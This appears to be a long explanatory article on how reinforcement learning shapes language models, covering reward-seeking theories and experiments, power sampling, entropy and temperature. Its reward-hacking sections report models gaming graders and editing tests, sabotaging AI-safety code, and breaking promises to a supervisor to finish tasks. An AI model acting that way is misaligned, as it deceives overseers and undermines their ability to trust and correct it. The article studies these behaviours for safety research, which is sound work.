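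OpenAI's automatic evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had produced good results, although some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off. A trial that measures whether users like a model's answers is poorly suited to detecting flattery, because users like flattering answers too.

The update is an example of a flawed reward in a widely used product, but it gives no evidence of reward-seeking, because a model that did not know ratings existed would have changed in the same way. If flattering answers get more thumbs-up, RL makes flattery more frequent, just as raters who believe a misconception would train a model to repeat it.

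### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against expecting RL to produce agents that mainly value reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO. Turner uses a strict definition of "reward optimizer": an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing the task if it must choose between them.

Turner's central example is a robot that learns to put away trash. A person presses a button whenever the robot succeeds, and each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button causes this strengthening, it still has no motive to press the button, because training has never reinforced a thought about it. If the robot's goal is now clean rooms, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons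 instead of cleaning.

Turner rejects the objection that RL must select for agents that want reward because it selects for high reward. By the same argument, evolution would have made people aim to pass on their genes, and most people do not. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours pursuing reward, the goal and red things equally.

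Some theorems guarantee that certain RL algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner considers them irrelevant here because they assume that the agent explores everything. A person could get a large reward from cocaine on the other side of the world, but someone who never tries it won't learn to seek it.

Turner allows that RL agents may value reward as a secondary matter, as many people value pleasure. Turner also acknowledges in the essay not yet having analysed what happens when RL starts from a pre-trained language model. This is a large gap because a language model has read about graders, tests and reward functions before RL starts. If it reasons about them in a successful rollout, RL can strengthen that reasoning. The robot begins with no concept of reward, so it has no such reasoning to strengthen. Turner later conceded this point but still expected that ordinary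 RL would not produce a reward optimizer in the strict sense.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, commented on the essay that gradient descent usually finds policies that get a lot of reward. He argued that if a model understands its situation well, choosing the action with the highest expected reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so he expects training to favour reward-seeking over time. He also thinks the comparison with people is weak, because much besides RL shapes what people want.

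The disagreement depends partly on how often the task and the reward differ. Christiano argued that incomplete exploration would favour the task over the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. The researcher Steve Byrnes replied that they may match in an agent's early experience, so that the agent comes to want the task, the reward or both. Lukas Finnveden thought this was less plausible when the two always differ slightly. For example, a model trained with RLHF can almost always get slightly more reward by working out which answer a rater will score highest. Byrnes agreed that this matters when other things are equal, but said that other features of training, such as regularisation, might still favour the policy with slightly lower reward.

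### Selection among motives

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research treat both sides of this dispute as applications of one principle. A pattern of computation in a model gains more influence the more it produces behaviour that training reinforces. Its final influence also depends on how likely it was at the start, as a Bayesian posterior depends on the prior. In current language models, much of that prior still comes from pre-training.

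Models with very different motives can earn the maximum reward. A model could aim at reward itself, or it could have an unrelated long-term goal and seek reward only because high-scoring models get deployed. It could also have a bundle of narrower motives and habits, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge, with perhaps one for passing tests and another for scoring well with the reward model. RL reinforces all of these equally as long as they lead to the same behaviour.

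Flawed scoring puts the motive that developers intend at a disadvantage. If 3 of 100 unit tests are wrong, a model that aims to write correct code passes 97, while a model that aims to pass the tests can pass all 100. This advantage matters only if, during training, the model tries the behaviour that passes the extra three. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish RL without having tried hacks that would have earned more reward, and so stay closer to their pre-trained behaviour.

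A model that relies on a set of habits does badly in an unfamiliar environment, where perhaps none of them fit. If the model also knows what would score well there, RL strengthens the more general motive that uses this knowledge. But when developers use only a handful of reward functions, one habit for each may be enough. The follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that this account omits an important possibility, that a model's own reflection could change its motives.

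### Selection among characters

Anthropic's account, *the persona selection model*, applies similar reasoning to characters. To predict stories, speeches and forum arguments, a language model has to learn how different kinds of people would continue them. Post-training then refines one character, the assistant that answers users. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give that response.

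This explains why, when researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. The two behaviors have little in common, but someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely than most to be malicious. If the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, the same answer is evidence only that the assistant follows instructions. Training on such prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, did not make the model broadly malicious.

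Anthropic does not claim that the assistant's character explains everything a model does, and its persona account allows for new abilities to emerge in post-training. Mallen and Shlegeris expect imitation to matter less as developers optimise behaviour harder. The persona account may therefore fit a lightly trained chatbot better than an agent trained on a hundred million rollouts, though nobody has established how much training it would take for the account to stop applying.

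### Reward hacking that spread

Anthropic researchers tested how reward hacking affects the rest of a model's behaviour (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They gave a pre-trained model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through additional training documents or in the prompt. They then ran RL on coding environments from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible.

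The model learned to hack its reward, as expected. It also began to behave badly in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the bad behaviour persisted in agentic tasks.

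Preventing the hacking also prevented the other bad behaviour, and more varied RLHF helped too. Inoculation prompting, which added a single line to the training prompt presenting hacking as acceptable, reduced the other bad behaviour by 75–90%, although the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases.

The inoculation result is hard to explain by reward alone, because the hacks and their scores stayed the same and only their apparent meaning changed. It fits the persona account well, since cheating against instructions suggests a different character from cheating on request. Sabotage that earns no reward also doesn't look like the pursuit of reward. The experiment therefore shows that hacking can change a model's general character, but not that the model aims at reward. It also doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the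 hacks and chose vulnerable environments. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation can still leave some undesirable behaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI needed a situation in which a reward-seeker would behave differently from a model that does what its users or developers want. They created one by changing the model's beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts, and trained the model under study to predict them. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer an explicit loop. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents that reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write different code.

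The opposing preferences are essential because when the documents in early experiments gave only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else would share it. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please users. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the trained copies had no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers applied the method to four stages of an RL run for OpenAI's o3, a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each stage, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later stages sided more with the grader, whichever party opposed it. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, which suggests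 that the models had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version reverses this. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

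| Stage of the o3 run | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by 68 at the late one. Before this training on documents, the late model already broke its promise about 87% of the time. So the documents about completion changed little, and the large effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A test in which the model could falsify a report produced the same pattern.

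These results are the best evidence so far that RL can make a model condition its behaviour on what it thinks the grader rewards. They do not contradict Turner's main claim, which uses a stricter definition. In the promise experiment, breaking the promise both completes the task and earns the grader's approval, so the model never has to choose between the two. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a reward-seeking model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

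The evidence comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the result with the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or Olmo may not have learned what the documents said. Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get reliable results and warn that a null result on a new model would be ambiguous.

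They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with RLVR until they cheated by modifying unit tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that the OpenAI model reasoned more openly about reward. Reward-seeking thus rose along with hacking in both models, but much more in the OpenAI model, as one would expect if a model can learn to hack with or without paying much attention to the grader.

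### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The o3 results describe a trend but don't explain its cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij with co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when RL favours reasoning about reward over habits that score well without it. Its hypothesis is that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

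A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own habit that always succeeds, and the model initially uses it 10% of the time. A general strategy of working out what the grader wants and doing it also always succeeds, but the model initially uses it 1% of the time. Using the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of RL learning slowly from rare successes, a habit needs about 13 units of training to reach 50%, and the general strategy needs about 108.

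With a single environment, the habit takes over long before the general strategy has made any progress. If 200 units are spread over 100 environments, each environment's habit gets only 2 units and rises from 10% to about 12%. As long as what the model learns about the general strategy in one environment carries over to the others, that strategy gets all 200 units and easily passes 50%.

In this calculation, the general strategy wins once there are more than about eight environments. If its starting probability were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would need about 76. A rarer strategy can therefore win if the training is varied enough. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar relation. Its boundary between habits and reward-seeking is roughly a straight line when starting probability and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

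Turner's essay anticipated part of this argument. Turner noted that when an agent trains on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them might reinforce thoughts about reward, while only its own task reinforces each task-specific habit. Turner added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. Following the user's instructions also works in almost every environment, so variety alone gives reward-seeking no advantage over it. Reward-seeking can gain an advantage only in environments where the grader rewards something other than what the instructions ask for. The o3 experiment does not test the hypothesis directly, since it compared earlier and later stages of one run rather than more and less varied training.

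### Telling an aim from a bundle of habits

Observing more ordinary behaviour would not show whether a model pursues reward, because different motives can produce the same behaviour on familiar tasks. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* therefore calls for evidence from inside models and from interventions that make those motives lead to different behaviour.

One such intervention is to change a model's beliefs. Suppose a coding model that skips difficult tests learns that its score now depends on the clarity of its comments instead of on tests. The model will probably keep skipping tests if that is a habit, but if it aims at a high score, it should stop and work on the comments. A model with that aim should also find new ways to score well in environments unlike any in training, where it has no habit to fall back on. Redwood's gpt-oss-120b model passed a modest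 test of this kind, in which the documents that changed its coding style never mentioned the hacks it had learned.

A model's written chain of thought is limited evidence of whether it pursues reward. The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues studied reasoned explicitly about graders in about 30% of transcripts on tests designed to detect reward-seeking. But a model may not act on what it writes about a grader, and it can also act on beliefs about the grader that it never writes down. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

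Intervening on such internal representations gives stronger evidence than detecting them. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward. We wouldn't expect this if the model had learned only a set of task habits, but the result doesn't show whether the model valued the reward or used its knowledge of the grader to work out what the task required.

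Turner's definition suggests a more demanding test, which makes a model choose between finishing a task for no reward and getting the reward without finishing it. A model that took the reward in many unfamiliar settings would have something close to a general aim. It would be harder to classify a model that did this only in coding environments, because doing what the grader rewards when writing code is itself a habit tied to a context. Mallen and Shlegeris treat the difference between such a habit and a general aim as a matter of degree, and Højmark and colleagues likewise measure reward-seeking only for a particular set of tasks.

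## Could a different way of sampling give the same result?

Developers mostly use RL to raise accuracy. If it does so by sharpening the model's probabilities, then sampling more sharply from the starting model should also raise accuracy without further training, and flattening the trained model's probabilities should bring back the variety that RL removed. Researchers have tried both methods.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses

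In the chess study by Shen and colleagues, sampling at a single temperature reproduced little of what RL had done. Lowering the temperature, the obvious way to sharpen a model, rescales each token's probabilities separately, which gives a different result from sharpening the probabilities of whole responses, even with the same exponent.

Suppose a response can start with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (probability 0.4). Ten equally likely endings can follow A. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1. Each response that starts with A has a probability of 0.06, while B with its likely ending has 0.36. The most likely response therefore starts with B, even though A is the more likely first token.

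At temperature 0.5, the program squares the first-token probabilities to get 0.36 and 0.16, which raises A to 69% after rescaling. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead gives the ten A responses a total of 10 × 0.0036 = 0.036 and the two B responses a total of 0.1296 + 0.0016 = 0.1312. After rescaling, B has 78%.

| | Starting model | Temperature 0.5 | Whole responses squared |
|---|---|---|---|
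| All ten A responses | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| B, likely ending | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| B, unlikely ending | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

Lowering the temperature made the most likely response less likely. Greedy decoding would never write it, because it starts with A.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two methods differ and call it a common misconception that they are the same. If $e$ stands for a possible ending and $\alpha$ for the exponent, the weights they give to a first token $a$ are

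$$\text{temperature: } \Big(\sum_e p(a, e)\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad \text{whole responses: } \sum_e p(a, e)^{\alpha}$$

Temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of the endings before applying the exponent, so it ignores how the probability is divided among them. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) writes the power-sampling weight as the temperature weight multiplied by a correction, $\sum_e p(e \mid a)^{\alpha}$. In the example, the correction is 0.1 for A and 0.82 for B, because one of B's endings is nearly certain. Computing the correction requires looking ahead to the possible endings, as computing a soft value does.

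### Karan and Du's sampler

Power sampling draws whole responses in proportion to their probability raised to a power. Nobody can do this exactly for a language model, because the rescaling step needs a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which compares only two responses at a time, so the sum cancels out. Their program works as follows, with an exponent of 4:

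1. It writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. It picks a random position in everything written so far and rewrites the text from there to the end of the block.
3. It keeps either the new version or the old one, by a rule that favours the more probable text.
4. After ten such attempts it writes the next block and repeats the process, up to 3,072 tokens.

If $y$ is the old text, $y'$ the new text and $q(y' \mid y)$ the chance of proposing $y'$ from $y$, the program accepts the new text with probability

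$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\, q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

In the two-token example, suppose the exponent is 2 and each attempt rewrites the whole response at temperature 1. The fraction then reduces to $p(y')/p(y)$. For a move from an A response to the likely B response, the ratio is 0.36/0.06 = 6, so the program always accepts it. It accepts the reverse move one time in six. After many attempts, it would hold the likely B response about 78% of the time.

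Karan and Du compared this sampler with GRPO models trained on competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. MATH500 contains test problems of the same kind, while HumanEval tests programming.

| Model and benchmark | Starting model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
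| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

With the Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the GRPO models had not been trained on. Much of the gain came from low temperature alone, which accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained by Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. The Phi results are a poor comparison with RL because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming much worse.

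Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. On MATH500, its pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed above GRPO's for every $k$ greater than 1 and matched the starting model's at large $k$. Its responses averaged 679 tokens, close to GRPO's 671 and longer than the starting model's 600, although the method does not explicitly encourage longer responses.

The sampler generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du note that this is roughly the inference compute used by one pass of GRPO over the same number of problems with eight rollouts each. However, RL uses that compute during training, while power sampling uses it for every answer. The multiplier also grows in proportion to response length. At 23,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's average on hard competition problems, the same settings would generate about 300 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

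Later methods are faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* estimates the correction for each token from short trial continuations and cuts the delay more than tenfold. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on positions where the model is uncertain. It reports speed-ups of up to 12.6 times, with 75.8% accuracy on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### A reward made from the model's own probabilities

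Power sampling uses no answer key, checker or human rating. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show what takes their place. Suppose RL with a KL penalty used the reward

$$R(y) = \beta(\alpha - 1)\log p_0(y)$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta} = p_0(y)\,p_0(y)^{\alpha-1} = p_0(y)^{\alpha}$$

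Power sampling therefore aims at the same distribution as RL that rewards a model for writing what it was already likely to write. Power sampling uses no information about correctness, so any gain in accuracy must come from knowledge the starting model already had. When it matches RL's score, that is good evidence that the starting model was already capable of doing as well. It is weaker evidence about how RL achieved its gain, because two different changes can produce the same score.

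The method also works where no checker exists. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge general helpfulness, it beat GRPO for all three models. But it cannot correct a confident error. In the earlier example, where a misconception makes up 70% of answers, an exponent of 4 would raise that share to 97% if each answer had only one wording.

### Where the match with RL breaks down

Talwar and colleagues found that practical samplers do not get close to the power distribution. These samplers act more like a search for probable text, and a cruder search does nearly as well. The researchers had the model write 16 versions of its answer in parallel at temperature 0.25 and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% with *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster power sampler, and 63.1% with low temperature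 alone.

They then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% on MATH500, up from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling, but Phi did worse than with the less accurate sampler. The Qwen base model collapsed into very short responses. This happens because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. A response of ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each is 37 times as likely as one of a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, and raising both responses' probabilities to the fourth power increases that ratio to about 1.8 million. Part of the success of power sampling may therefore depend on samplers not matching the power distribution exactly.

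The gap between power sampling and RL was larger on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Karan and Du's power sampler on three base models and compared it with RL versions of the same models. On MATH-500, the sampler added 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points, or 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. The baseline already used temperature 0.6, so it included some of the benefit of sharpening. On AIME competition problems, the sampler gave no consistent gain for the two Qwen3 models they tested. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the 8,192-token limit may have contributed.

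Zhang and colleagues also let Qwen3-4B-Base write and took the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which was about 4% of positions. This resembles the token-swapping experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, but with additional controls:

| Method on 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, base model's top token where the two differ | 14.7% |
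| Same opening, RL model's top token where the two differ | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

Starting the base model's response with a word that the RL model habitually opens with recovered about a third of the gain. Where the two models' predictions differed, always choosing the base model's most probable token added only 1.5 points, whereas choosing the RL model's added 5.2. Sharpening the base model's distribution at those positions was therefore not enough, because the RL model gave the highest probability to different tokens there. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%, although the RL model used the word nearly six times per response.

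Sharpening can also harm methods that combine several answers. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026), power sampling lowered the score of a majority vote over eight responses in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. This can happen in the two-token example if all ten A responses reach the correct answer by different routes and B's likely ending is wrong. The correct answer then starts with 60% of the probability and falls to 22% after squaring. In the case Yang and colleagues examined most closely, the total probability of correct responses rose, but that of the leading wrong answer rose more.

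### How reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Undoing RL through sampling would require restoring the entropy the model lost during RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this loss as a feedback loop, in which a model that repeats its successes explores less and so finds fewer new successes to reinforce.

Reinforcing a token can raise or lower entropy, depending on how likely the token already was. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.33. Raising the common token to 0.95 lowers entropy to 0.20, while raising the rare one to 0.2 increases it to 0.50. But when both tokens work equally well, the common one gets most of the reinforcement.

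Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the loss in eleven open models, using three RL algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. A simple formula fitted the relation between performance $R$ and entropy $H$:

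$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Since $e^H$ is the effective number of options, performance rises linearly as that number falls. When entropy reaches zero, the model has one option left and the formula gives a maximum performance of $b - a$. The formula also fits the timing, since a 73% fall from a starting entropy of up to 0.6 would produce between 73% and 79% of the total gain.

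Later work found a weaker link between falling entropy and rising accuracy than the formula suggests. In the comparisons in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), RL methods ranked differently by accuracy than by entropy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71.0% of MATH500, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

Some of the drop in entropy may come from PPO-style limits on each update rather than from the reward. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that these limits changed entropy even when the rewards were random.

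### Temperature during training

During RL, sampling temperature also affects what the model learns. Suppose a useful token has a probability of 1% and its only alternative has 99%. The model samples the useful token about once in 100 draws at temperature 1, but only about once in 2,100 at temperature 0.6.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested three training temperatures on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on worked solutions. Entropy in this table includes the effect of the training temperature, and all accuracy figures come from sampling at temperature 0.6.

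| Training temperature | Entropy during RL | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | | 62.0% | 48.4% |
| 0.6 | began near 0.15, stayed below 0.2 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| 0.85 | rose from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| 1.0 | fell from 0.4 to 0.22 | 65.3% | 56.7% |

The middle temperature, 0.85, did best, although it practically tied with 1.0 on AIME 2025. According to the paper, 0.6 gave the model too little variety to learn from, while 1.0 produced more failures early on, which pushed the model towards safer choices. Entropy rose at 0.85, so RL does not always reduce it.

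The best temperature depends on the task and the model. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training on programming worked better at higher temperatures than at 0.6, but the higher settings risked a runaway rise in entropy. Entropy can also collapse, and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a high temperature delays this collapse without preventing it.

More entropy does not always help. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the pre-training loss to make models' next-token probabilities more peaked or flatter before RL. The more peaked models did better at mathematics after RL. Variety helps RL only if some of the alternatives can succeed, and a flatter distribution also makes the model sample more tokens that cannot.

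### Why a higher temperature does not bring the variety back

The same problem arises when a user raises the temperature of a finished model. Suppose that after RL, token B has a probability of 98%, an equally good token C has 1%, and a thousand unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1%.

| Temperature | B | C | All unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 3.1% | 31% |
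| 2 | 23% | 2.4% | 74% |

C's probability rises a little and then falls, while most of the probability goes to unsuitable tokens. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a simplified model of text. As the temperature rises, precision, roughly the share of a language model's output that is plausible, falls. Recall, the share of plausible text that the language model covers, commonly rises at first and then drops below where it began. This happens because most of the vocabulary is unsuitable at most positions, which is also true of real text because of grammar and meaning.

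RL also leaves the probabilities at most token positions almost unchanged, as the token-swapping experiment showed. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities at those positions too, and a single bad token can spoil a long solution. This helps explain why Yue and colleagues recovered only a little coverage when they raised an RL model's temperature until its entropy matched its base model's. Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on their RL model, and pass@256 was highest at 0.6.

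*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* found that models solve different problems at different temperatures. Spreading many attempts across several temperatures raised the results of four Qwen3 models by an average of 7.3 points over a single temperature, and let base models perform comparably to RL-trained ones.

Verine and colleagues recommend training for variety first and lowering the temperature later. Loss functions designed to increase variety improved recall in most of their experiments, but they tested these as replacements for ordinary next-token training, not in RL. Within RL, *SCOPE-RL* (2025) controlled entropy by adjusting how strongly the model learned from successful responses, and improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

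A user who cannot retrain the model can change the prompt. In verbalized sampling, a method from 2025, the user asks for several responses at once, with a probability for each. A model that always tells the same joke when asked for one has to write different jokes when asked for five. The model writes these probabilities as text, so they may not match the ones it uses to choose tokens.

Someone with access to both the base and RL models can also combine them. When Zhang and colleagues used the RL model's tokens only where the two models' most likely tokens differed, pass@256 on the AIME problems was 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be chance, but the lead over the RL model was statistically significant. Choosing one of the two models at random for each response, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, reached only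 61.5%. The gain therefore came from mixing the models within a response, which requires running both for every token.

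## What temperature and other sampling settings do and do not determine

Changing the temperature of a finished model does not reproduce most of what RL does or restore the variety that RL removes, but it has a large effect on the text that users see. Raising the temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, so some people call it a creativity setting. Setting it to zero makes the model always choose the most likely token, and some people do this in the hope of preventing false statements. However, changing how the model chooses each token does not guarantee that the whole text will be creative or true.

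### Variation between runs

Temperature determines how often a program draws a token other than the most likely one. Hydari and Iqbal calculate this for their toy customer-service agent, which has four possible actions with fixed raw scores. The last column below adds the chance that two independent runs take the same first action, which is the sum of the squared action probabilities.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask for clarification | Deny request | Two runs agree |
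|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 47% |
| 2 | 45% | 26% | 21% | 8% | 32% |

If the agent faced ten such choices in a row, two runs would match on all ten about 7% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 0.05% of the time at temperature 1.

In practice, once the runs differ, they no longer face the same choices. One agent reads the order record while the other waits for a human colleague, and each continues from what it has learned. Hydari and Iqbal point out that each action changes what the agent observes before its next action. In one of their examples, a data agent filters customers by the status "active" in one run and by "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by only a few tokens, but every later calculation uses different data.

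A higher temperature also makes a long response more likely to go wrong somewhere. Suppose that at every position the model gives a suitable token a probability of 99.9% and an unsuitable one 0.1%.

| Temperature | Chance of the unsuitable token | Chance of at least one in 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 3% | practically 100% |

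The rise is steeper when thousands of unsuitable tokens share that 0.1%, as they do in a real vocabulary. But many of these tokens do no harm, and a model that checks its work can recover from some of those that do.

Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, looked for the positions where a random draw does the most damage. They define the sampling risk of a partial response $x$ as

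$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[R(x, v)\big]$$

Here $R(x)$ is 1 if greedy decoding from that point reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average result when the program samples one token $v$ and then continues greedily. If 30% of the samples at some position lead to a wrong answer that greedy decoding would have avoided, the risk there is 0.3.

Researchers took 100 school mathematics problems that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B solved under greedy decoding, and examined the positions where its first choice was a whole number. One problem required the price of a pair of soccer cleats. The greedy choice, "20", led to the correct total of 115. When the researchers substituted "30", the model continued with "30 - 20 = 10", used 10 as the price and reached 105. The positions with a high risk of such an error tended to be those where the model's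 probabilities were spread out.

Because all 100 solutions were correct to begin with, a random draw could introduce errors but could not improve the number correct. The experiment therefore does not show how often a random draw leads to a correct solution when greedy decoding would have produced a wrong one.

Troshin and colleagues then trained a small classifier to recognise risky positions from the model's internal activity. They used greedy decoding at those positions and sampled everywhere else. On three sets of mathematics problems, this gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than min-p, a rule that drops tokens far less probable than the most probable one. The difference was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew above that. A single temperature for the whole response is crude because some positions have many good continuations and others have only one.

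### What stays the same at every temperature

Changing the temperature leaves the model's weights and the ranking of next tokens in any given context the same. The agent chooses "Deny request" in about one run in 1,300 at temperature 0.5 and one in 13 at temperature 2, but it remains the least likely option throughout.

Temperature cannot add to what a model knows, because that knowledge is in the weights. A higher setting may produce a correct answer that the model ranks low, but it also raises the chance of similarly ranked wrong answers by about as much. Likewise, temperature doesn't change the tendencies that RL has trained into a model, only how often they appear in its output. If a coding model's most likely action is to edit the test file, a low temperature makes it do so more consistently, but if the edit is a rare second choice, a low temperature mostly hides it. Someone who tests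 a model only at a low temperature could therefore miss a behaviour that users at a higher one will occasionally see.

Changing the temperature can change which whole response is most probable, even though it keeps the order of the tokens at each step. In the earlier example with two possible first tokens, the most probable response at temperature 1 starts with B, the less likely token. It has a probability of 36%, against 6% for each of the ten responses that start with A. At temperature 0.1, the B response falls to 1.7% and each A response rises to 9.8%.

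Greedy decoding often fails to find the most probable response under the model because it picks the most probable token at each step without accounting for how that choice affects the probabilities of later tokens. To be sure of finding the most probable response, a program would have to rule out every other one, and there are far too many to check one by one.

Finding the most probable response would not always help, since it can be very short. Greedy decoding can even hide an ability. For example, the small transformers in the parity experiment did better at temperature 1 than under greedy decoding, where they always guessed the answer and stopped.

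### Low temperature and false statements

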